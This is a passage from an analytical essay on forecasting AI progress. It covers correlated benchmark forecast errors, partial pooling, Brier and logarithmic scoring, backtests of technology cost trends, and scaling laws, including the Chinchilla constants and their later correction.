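Suppose scores in two fields rise by 10 and 5 points a year, each with independent random variation of about 2 points. Over ten years, the scores would have a correlation of about 0.99 because both rise. But the errors in forecasting them would be uncorrelated, so twenty such fields would count as twenty separate cases. Conversely, if one company specialised in programming and another in medicine, scores in the two fields might be negatively correlated across the models available on a given day. But a shortage of chips would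 delay progress in both fields, so the forecast errors could still be positively correlated.

Epoch AI acknowledges part of this problem in a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of this correlation arises because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

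Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by taking 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, and correlating the residuals. The average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. If 0.71 were the right value of ρ, twenty domains would count as about 1.4 independent ones.

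There are good reasons not to use the correlation between Krakauer's residuals to judge whether forecasts for the best models will miss together. The residuals measure how models differ from other models of their time. A small, cheap model falls below the line on every benchmark, which raises the correlation but has nothing to do with errors in forecasts for the best models. He also fitted the lines to data from the whole period, which a forecaster would not have had. And straight lines fit badly where scores flatten near 100%, so some of the correlation could come from the same misfit on several benchmarks.

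One could measure ρ directly by forecasting each domain from a series of past dates, using only what was known at the time, and correlating the forecast errors. None of the analyses above does this, and modern AI's short history limits the data: 2019 to 2025 contains only about six separate one-year periods. If two domains' errors had a correlation of 0.5 over six periods, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Adding more pairs of domains would help only to a limited extent, because they would all cover the same six years.

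Ho and colleagues tested how well their pooled trend would have predicted later progress if they had extended it from September 2024. They chose that date because it was just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model. One change in training thus seems to have raised the pooled score above its earlier trend, though a pooled score can't show how evenly the change affected the separate domains.

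### Two readings of a common factor

A strong common factor reduces the independent evidence that many domains provide, but it also makes each domain more informative about the others. Suppose that forecasts for programming and law have errors of the same size, with a correlation of 0.8. If progress in programming is one standard error above its forecast, we should raise the forecast for law by 0.8 of a standard error, and its remaining uncertainty falls by 40%. With a correlation of 0.1, we should raise it by only 0.1 of a standard error, and the uncertainty hardly changes. A high correlation therefore lets us learn about a field with poor data from one with good data, even though it makes twenty domains provide little more evidence than one.

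In Norton's terms, a common factor could be the kind of fact that justifies an induction, as the uniformity of elements justifies the chemist's conclusion about bismuth. Whether it is depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

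The forecast for a field that nobody is working on depends on which world we are in. The field would improve anyway in the deep world but stay where it is in the contingent world, where a field keeps improving only if developers keep paying for work on it.

AI progress has sometimes been narrow and sometimes broad. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Ruan and colleagues' results fit fairly well with the idea that a single underlying ability drives performance across tasks. Within each family of models built to the same recipe, the first principal component of benchmark scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But more compute could also improve several separate abilities at once, if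 the training data covered them all.

Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though even that is compatible with wide generalisation. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers had not trained for. If general capability predicted scores on it, that would considerably support the deep reading. This test is difficult for outsiders to run because they don't know what the training data contain.

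Krakauer also looked for structure beneath the common factor by subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24, which he took as a sign of specialised abilities not captured by the general factor. The negative average is weak evidence for this, because when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, as these did, subtracting it makes each model's remainders add up to about zero, and the average correlation must then be near −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more interesting, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

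Even if a common factor perfectly explained the differences between models, they could all still share the same weakness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A forecaster could correctly infer from the next model's gains in programming that it will also be better at law, and still be wrong about whether it can do a lawyer's job.

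### What could break the pattern

A correlation measured on past models may not hold if developers train new ones differently. The obvious candidate for such a change is training aimed at tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster relying on the old correlation would expect the resulting gains in mathematics and programming to carry over to fields where such training does little.

Krakauer found hints of such a split. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those released in the following months, and 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He notes that the last figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm anything. Some of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated by then, which by itself tends to lower correlations.

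The choice of benchmarks creates a less obvious problem. People design benchmarks with current models in mind and tend to notice those on which the best models do poorly. Developers then work to raise the scores. If researchers kept only the benchmarks on which scores later rose, they would get twenty rising curves whether AI was improving in most fields or in just a few. The Bayes factor between these two possibilities would be close to 1, so the twenty curves together would add almost nothing to the case for general progress.

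Actual selection is less extreme than that, but it is probably biased in the same direction. Benchmarks, like training problems, are easier to produce for fields with checkable answers. Ho and colleagues think their set of 38 benchmarks is likely skewed towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight in the pooled score without adding any questions.

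The effective-number formula can't correct for this because it treats misses as random error, which more data reduces. If every field was included partly because AI was improving in it, the average is too high, and adding more fields chosen the same way won't fix that. Correlations among the included benchmarks can't reveal the problem, because the fields that would show it are missing.

### Partial pooling

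A forecaster with a trend for one domain and an average trend across many can combine them by partial pooling, which takes a weighted mean of the two. We can calculate the best weight from τ, the standard deviation of true trends between domains, and σ, the standard error of the one domain's estimated trend. This standard error is large if the domain has few data points or they are noisy.

Let w be the weight on the domain's own estimate and 1 − w the weight on the average. The combined estimate is wrong for two reasons: it takes in a share w of the domain's estimation error, and a share 1 − w of the true difference between the domain and the average. If these are unrelated, the expected squared error is

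w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ² = (1 − w)τ², and so

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete seems to be doubling 4 times a year in one domain, while the average across domains is 2 doublings a year. All the numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

| Spread between domains (τ) | Error of own trend (σ) | Weight on own trend | Combined estimate, doublings a year | Growth in a year |
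|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% | 2.2 | 4.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 74% | 3.5 | 11-fold |
| 2 | 1.5 | 64% | 3.3 | 9.7-fold |

In the first row, domains are much alike and the domain being forecast has poor data, so its apparent speed is probably mostly noise. In the second row, domains are just as alike, but the domain's own data are precise enough to show that it really is unusual. In the third row, the data are as poor as in the first, but the domain's own trend still gets most of the weight because domains differ so much that the average is little help in predicting any one of them.

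The choice between broad and narrow evidence therefore depends on quantities that we can estimate, at least in principle. Fitting the domain's trend gives the standard error σ. The spread τ is harder to estimate, because noise accounts for some of the differences between estimated trends. The variance of those estimates is about τ² + σ², so we subtract σ² to get τ². If twenty domains each had a standard error of 1.5 and their estimated trends had a standard deviation of 1.58, we would estimate τ² as 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25, as in the first row.

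Twenty domains are too few to estimate the variance precisely. Even if their errors were independent, the observed variance of 2.5 would have a standard error of about 0.8. If the true variance were one standard error higher, τ would be about 1 and the combined estimate would be 2.6 instead of 2.2. It would therefore be reasonable to report the forecast for several values of τ.

The spread τ is also easy to confuse with the correlation ρ. Domains can progress at very different rates and still all slow down together when compute runs short. Partial pooling would then estimate each domain's past trend well, but every forecast based on those trends would overestimate progress. The derivation also assumes the average of 2 is known. If the twenty trends behind it have strongly correlated errors, the average is nearly as uncertain as a single trend.

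Pooling fails when the domain is unlike the ones in the pool. Suppose progress in a kind of laboratory work has stalled, and the forecaster correctly estimates its trend at zero, but from so few data points that the standard error is 1.5. If she pools it with software benchmarks using the first row's τ of 0.5, she gets 1.8 doublings a year, or about 3.5-fold annual growth, when the true growth is zero. The error comes from τ, which measures how much software benchmarks differ from each other, while laboratory work may differ from them by much more.

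She could pool it only with other fields that depend on slow physical experiments, or use a larger τ. Either way, she faces the reference class problem again and needs to know enough about laboratory work to judge which fields resemble it.

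## How forecasts are tested, and the record in other technologies

Forecasters can check judgements like these by comparing their forecasts with what happened. As with the forecast of snow, one failure is usually not enough to tell a bad forecast from bad luck, so a fair test needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Testers average each score over all the questions, and lower is better.

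Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of the same ten events, five of which happen. The cautious forecaster says 50% every time. The moderate forecaster gives 80% to five events she thinks likely and 20% to the other five. Four of her likely events happen, and so does one of her unlikely ones. The bold forecaster sorts the events the same way but gives 99% and 1% instead.

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
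|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Moderate | 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Bold | 99% and 1% | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The moderate forecaster favored the correct outcome on eight questions, where her squared error was 0.2² = 0.04 each. On the other two, it was 0.8² = 0.64 each. Her average over the ten questions is 0.16.

The bold forecaster beats the cautious one on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty on a single question is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. It is infinite if an event happens that the forecaster gave zero probability. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how harmful it is to be nearly certain and wrong.

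Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe, and statisticians call such rules proper. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but says p, the Brier score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p = q. If we scored her by the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of the squared difference, she would do best by saying 100% for anything she thought more likely than not.

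If we treat two forecasters' probabilities as rival hypotheses, the difference between their total logarithmic scores is Good's weight of evidence for one over the other. Over the ten questions, the moderate forecaster beats the cautious one by 1.9, or about 8 decibans. This is a Bayes factor of about 7, so ten questions are too few to show with much confidence which forecaster is better.

### Calibration, sharpness and skill

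A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as she says they will, so that about 80% of the events she calls 80% likely happen. Her forecasts are sharp if they are close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but her forecasts don't help us tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who calls events 99% likely is sharp, but she is poorly calibrated if only 80% of those events happen.

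Both qualities affect the Brier score, which is 0.25 for anyone who says 50% every time. Events happened 80% of the time in the moderate forecaster's likely group and 20% of the time in her unlikely group. Both frequencies are 0.3 away from the overall frequency of 50%, and this separation lowers her score by 0.3² = 0.09. The bold forecaster gets the same reduction for the same groups, but her probabilities are 0.19 away from the true frequencies, which adds 0.19² = 0.036 and brings her score to 0.196.

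Whether a score is good depends on how hard the questions were. Skill measures how far a forecaster improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline score).

Compared with always saying 50%, the moderate forecaster's skill is 36% and the bold one's is 22%. Suppose instead that the questions ask whether AI will break the record on various benchmarks within a year, and that it does so 95% of the time. Anyone who always says 95% will have a Brier score of 0.0475, so a forecaster who scores 0.05 on these questions shows no skill, even though that score looks excellent. For trends, the usual baselines are no change or a continuation of the recent trend.

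Forecasters of quantities such as prices often give intervals. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the forecast, and over many forecasts about 90% of such intervals should contain the true value. Coverage is the proportion that do. A forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage by making nine intervals extremely wide and the tenth extremely narrow, so testers also need to check the widths. They need a fair number of forecasts too. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes six independent forecasts has only a 53% chance that all six 90% intervals contain the true value. Three or more misses would be much more worrying, since she has less than a 2% chance of missing that many.

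### Why a good fit to the past is not a test

A flexible enough formula can fit any past data, as the series 1, 3, 5, 7 showed. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) gives a real example from its comparison of six formulas for how a technology's cost falls. One formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, makes cost depend on both time and cumulative production, the number of units made so far. It fitted past costs well but made large and inconsistent errors on later costs, so the paper dropped it from its main comparison.

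They link this failure to the difficulty of separating the effect of learning through production from other causes of progress. As a made-up example, let the yearly percentage fall in cost be b + w × g, where g is the yearly percentage growth of cumulative production. Suppose that production has always grown by 20% a year and cost has always fallen by 10%. Then b = 10 and w = 0 fit the data perfectly, but so do b = −50 and w = 3. If production growth slows to 10%, the first pair of values implies that cost will keep falling by 10% a year, while the second implies that it will rise by 20%. We can't tell from the past data which pair is right, because production always grew at the same rate.

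A backtest is a better check. The tester picks a past date, fits the trend using only the data available then, forecasts later values and records the errors. She then repeats this for the next date. A series of 20 yearly values yields 105 forecasts if each uses six years of data. These tests are far from independent, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out for forecasts of a single technology. Forecasts made in 2004 and 2005 use mostly the same data, and if both are for 2010, they are checked against the same value.

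Separate questions can overlap just as badly. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of twenty AI milestones, another gives 50%, and a single new model then achieves all twenty. If we treated the milestones as independent, the weight of evidence for the first forecaster would be 41 decibans, a Bayes factor of about 12,000. But if the release of that model settled all the questions together, they count as one, and the weight is only 2 decibans. This is an extreme example of how correlated errors reduce the effective number of cases.

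### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They backtested forecasting rules including two well-known ones, Moore's law and Wright's law. Moore's law, in the general form they used, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Gordon Moore's original version was about the number of transistors on a chip. Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who proposed it in 1936, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

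Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good. The reason is that production also grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then

cost = (cumulative production)^(−a/g),

which is Wright's law. The two rules can only come apart when production leaves its exponential path. Wright's law also had an advantage that a real forecaster would lack. To use it for a given year, one needs to know how much the industry will have produced by then, and the backtest supplied the actual figure.

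Their results suggest that forecast error depends much more on the technology than on the formula, with differences between technologies about ten times as large as differences between formulas. The formula may matter more for new technologies, where there is little data to rule formulas out. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, found that different reasonable assumptions about how learning spreads between designs and regions led to materially different cost projections, even with the same learning rate.

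The errors started large and grew with the forecast horizon. On average, the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost rose linearly, by about 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents based on the expected error. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the top of the range was more than 25 times the bottom, compared with four times for 2020.

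### How fast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effects of the shocks are permanent because each year's change is added to the previous year's value.

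Suppose the shocks are independent, each with variance K², and a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes. Her forecast for h years ahead will be wrong for two reasons.

1. Her estimate of the drift is an average over m shocks, so its error has variance K²/m. Extending the trend for h years multiplies this error by h and its variance by h², which gives K²h²/m.
2. There will be h new shocks before the forecast date, and together they have variance K²h.

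Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

variance of forecast error = K² × (h + h²/m).

| Years ahead (h) | h + h²/m with m = 5 | h + h²/m with m = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 30 | 16 |
| 20 | 100 | 45 |

With five yearly changes as data, forecasting ten years ahead instead of five triples the variance, from 10 to 30, and makes the typical error about 1.7 times as large. New shocks cause most of the error when the number of years forecast (h) is smaller than the number of yearly changes in the data (m). When h is larger than m, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the trend itself.

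She also has to estimate K from the same few changes. With m = 5, this doubles the expected ratio of squared error to her estimate of K², so forecasts from short records need even wider intervals than the table suggests.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. With m = 5, they could make 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for at most 20 years ahead. Because so many of these forecasts overlapped, Farmer and Lafond ran the same backtest on simulated data sets of the same size and checked whether the real errors were within the simulated range. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts.

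They attributed the excess to correlation between successive years, meaning that an unusually large fall in cost tends to be followed by another. When they added one parameter for this correlation, with the same value for every technology, the errors agreed with the simulations at horizons from 1 to 20 years. They chose that value (0.63) to match those same errors, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for the formula. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which predicted errors that were too small. Still, if the formula had the wrong shape, fitting one parameter would probably not have matched the errors at all twenty horizons.

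The choice of technologies may have made progress look more predictable than it was. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full period. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the 53 that remained, progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, although the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

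### One trend, many errors

The solar panel forecast in Farmer and Lafond combines narrow and broad evidence. The trend comes from solar panels alone. Their price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, and extending this from 82 cents per watt in 2013 gives about 15 cents in 2030. The estimate of the forecast's error also draws on other technologies, because it uses a correlation between successive years that comes from all 53 technologies.

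If we used solar data alone and assumed independent shocks, we would calculate about a 1.3% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Allowing for correlated shocks raises that chance to about 5% and gives a 95% interval for the 2030 price of about 2 cents to $1.18. The evidence from other technologies therefore made the forecast less certain, and probably better calibrated.

An average trend would have been of little use, because the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year while the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2%. Where domains differ this much, partial pooling gives most of the weight to a domain's own trend. The way forecasts go wrong seems to vary less, so there is more to gain from pooling the errors. Pooling them depends on an assumption that Farmer and Lafond call bold, which is that all the technologies follow the same kind of random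 process and differ only in their drift and the size of their shocks.

They also found that faster trends were less steady. The typical yearly shock was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, both in logarithms of cost. If this holds elsewhere, forecasts that extend a very fast trend should have larger errors than forecasts that extend a slow trend of the same length.

### Experts against trends

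The closest direct comparison outside AI between specialists' judgement and trend extrapolation is of energy technology costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert elicitations, in which specialists state their probabilities for future costs, with four trend models that were versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. They produced forecasts from various past years and checked them against actual 2019 costs for the six technologies that had both kinds of data.

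The trend models did better overall than the experts. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely to contain the 2019 cost, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Both methods were too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost in five of the six cases. These figures come from CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre connected with one of the authors.

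Six technologies are a small sample. If the models and the experts were equally good, the models would still be closer in at least five of six independent cases 11% of the time. These cases were not independent, since all six were energy technologies and the forecasts were tested against costs in the same year, at most ten years later. Meng and colleagues think costs fell faster than expected because policy and market changes affected the whole energy sector, which would make the six cases closer to a single case. They warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

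The finding that experts were overconfident has more support. Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', but the experts' ranges for 2019 costs had often missed the outcome. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that retrospective reviews have often found serious overconfidence of this kind.

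A consistent bias in one direction would be harder to correct for. *Clean technology cost projections* describes many forecasts as still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. But Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

A fixed rule applied to measured costs did better than the experts' forecasts. The experts had information that the rule didn't use, such as new designs and planned policies, but they seem to have overestimated how informative it was. The comparison doesn't show that broad evidence beats narrow evidence, because both sides were forecasting one technology at a time. A trend in the price of wind turbines is as specific to its field as an engineer's opinion about them.

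Experts may do better when they don't have to forecast costs themselves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues for new technologies that have no cost record. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs to be customised. The researchers then use the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. In checks on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. Three technologies are again very few, and wide ranges overlap easily. But it is sensible to use specialists' knowledge to choose the reference class and then take the numbers from that class's measured record.

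### From unit costs to AI capabilities

All these tests used costs in dollars, so a fall from $100 to $50 and one from $10 to $5 both halve what the buyer pays. Even dollar costs are hard to compare when the product changes. Farmer and Lafond mention television sets, which improved so much that a set from one decade is hardly the same product as a set from another. AI capabilities have no natural unit like the dollar, so researchers have to construct a scale, and equal steps on it may not mean equal progress.

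Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the trend while AIs' horizons were in this easier range could overestimate later progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They add that the human times are uncertain, because METR used an expert's value for 29% of the tasks.

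They compared ways of estimating the horizons by fitting each one to part of the data and scoring its predictions for the rest, using the Brier and logarithmic scores, among others. Their estimates did better than the standard ones. This tests how well a horizon describes existing AIs, but not whether the trend will continue, because the release dates aren't used in the fitting.

The error formula for technology costs also depends on the scale. It assumes that drift and shocks stay the same size as a technology improves, which can't be true of benchmarks that saturate. The formula applies more naturally to the inputs of AI. The 53 technologies included transistors, memory chips and hard drives, so the backtests are fairly direct evidence about the future price of computing, but much less direct evidence about what AI will do with that computing.

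Moore's law began as an observation about computing hardware, but as Sarma and colleagues discuss, chip companies then adopted it as a target and coordinated their investment around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The trend's long success may therefore reflect how hard companies worked to keep up with it more than how regular technological progress is. The same could happen with AI, where optimistic forecasts attract money and researchers.

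### What is missing for AI

In a review drafted mostly by AI and then checked and revised by human researchers, Sarma and colleagues conclude that AI forecasting lacks the basic means of validation. No forecast of when AGI will arrive has yet come true or failed clearly enough for us to judge calibration. Most of the influential models come from a single team or individual. Some have received thoughtful critiques, but independent researchers have not systematically reproduced the models' results, checked their code for errors or tested other assumptions, as they would in climate modelling or macroeconomics.

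Their review rates trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust, and specific dates for AGI as weak. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. Compute probably rates well because it is physical and countable, but it is also the signal least directly related to what AI will be able to do.

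Validation also requires outcomes that people can trust. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick entry on a public leaderboard was a specially tuned version that differed substantially from the released model. A forecast of the leaderboard's top score could have been right or wrong because of a model that the public never received.

Waiting for AGI would not help much in comparing forecasting models, because its arrival is a single event. Suppose one model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 20%. If AGI arrives by then, the Bayes factor is 3 in favour of the first model, or about 5 decibans. If it doesn't, the factor is 2 in favour of the second, or about 3 decibans. Either result would be weaker evidence than the ten questions gave for choosing between the cautious and moderate forecasters.

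Forecasts about nearer and narrower results, such as next year's benchmark scores, can be checked, and the outcomes of some are already known. These outcomes can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated on such questions. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the same forecaster could still be badly calibrated on a distant and loosely defined event like AGI, so using her record there requires assuming that her skill carries over.

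## Training experiments: from loss to task performance

Researchers often can't separate the effect of production from that of time using cost records, but they can avoid this problem with experiments. An AI developer can measure the effects of text and parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) separately by training one model on more text and another with more parameters. Scaling laws come from these kinds of experiments.

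### What the experiments varied

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

Training experiments measure a model's error by its loss, which is the logarithmic score applied to text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is its average score over the whole text.

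The loss fell smoothly as a power of each input, provided that the other inputs weren't limiting performance. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute, optimally allocated, cut it by 11%. Some of these trends held as the input grew more than ten-millionfold. Changing the model's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly to train larger models. Under their rule, a thousand times the compute calls for a model about 155 times as large but only 6.5 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found instead that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, or about 32 times each for the same increase in compute. They based this on over 400 models, with 70 million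 to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To test the finding, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

Both studies found smooth curves but gave developers contradictory advice. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers traced the conflict to choices such as which parameters to count and how to tune each model's training. These choices matter most for small models, the ones researchers extrapolate from.

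### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A and B set the size of the loss added by having a finite model and finite data, and α and β determine how fast that added loss shrinks as N and D grow.

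The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

With ten times both, the result is

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this step takes a hundred times the compute. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. It could never exceed 18%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.69. The step also goes far beyond the data, since the larger model has over 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit.

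In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI later corrected the constants. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of points in a published chart and refitted the same formula. The original fit was off because the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

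| | Floor (E) | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants, Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published constants, ten times both | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Corrected constants, Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Corrected constants, ten times both | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

The losses predicted by the two fits differ by about 0.03 for Chinchilla and by 0.07 after the tenfold step. With the corrected constants, the predicted loss stays slightly above the original forecast of 1.81 even with unlimited model size and data. This minimum has a standard error of 0.03, however, so it could be somewhat lower.

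The advice to scale model and data equally survived the correction. With compute fixed, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. The model-size term then falls by α% of itself and the data term rises by β% of itself, so the best split is where

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. The corrected constants give 0.028 on both sides. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best split in two other ways, and both agreed with the corrected fit. Their conclusion about equal growth was therefore much better supported than their more specific claim about the exact constants. They had also reported one exponent to within 0.001. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this precision would have required about 600,000 training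 runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500.

### Broad range, narrow conclusion

A scaling law covers a broad range of model sizes and compute, but it supports a narrow conclusion because it predicts only the loss on a fixed kind of text. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on other text, including books and Wikipedia. The loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell as the loss on the original text fell. This makes the conclusion somewhat broader, but it is still about predicting text.

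Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, compares such regularities with laws of physics. The same law of gravity describes falling objects and the moon's orbit, whereas the regularities of deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings. A scaling law that covers a ten-millionfold range of compute may therefore still not hold in settings unlike those where it was measured.

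Anyone who uses loss to predict a model's abilities, or to predict when general AI will arrive, needs a premise that connects loss to ability. This premise is not trivial, because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% probability to giving it 90%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by only 0.00045, which is too little to notice. A model could also lower its loss by 0.1 by getting better at predicting common phrases, without learning any arithmetic.

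### How often task scores follow the loss

In the simplest version of the premise, a downstream task's score follows the loss along a smooth curve, such as

score = a × e^(cL) + b,

where a, b and c are constants fitted to small models. If the curve holds, researchers can put in the loss they expect for a larger model and read off its score.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. They sorted the tasks into six categories and found that only 18 (39%) followed such a curve closely.

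| Category | What happens to the score as models improve at predicting text |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a smooth curve of the expected form |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example by rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It tends to improve but varies a lot around the trend |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then rises steeply and levels off |

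Breakthroughs, often called emergent abilities, are especially hard to forecast. The small models all score near chance, so their scores don't indicate when performance will rise.

The 39% can serve as a rough probability for the bridging premise. Suppose we pick one of these tasks at random and would be 95% sure of our forecast if its score followed the curve. The guaranteed support for the forecast is then 0.95 × 0.39, or 37%. But the 46 tasks are not a random sample of what people want from AI, so the figure could be quite different for other kinds of work. Loss may also be a reasonable guide to average performance, even if it is a poor guide to a particular skill. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that scores averaged over many domains follow smooth curves even though single tasks often don't.

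Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, could reverse a comparison between training sets. They compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a set of questions about conversations. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster when they measured the loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

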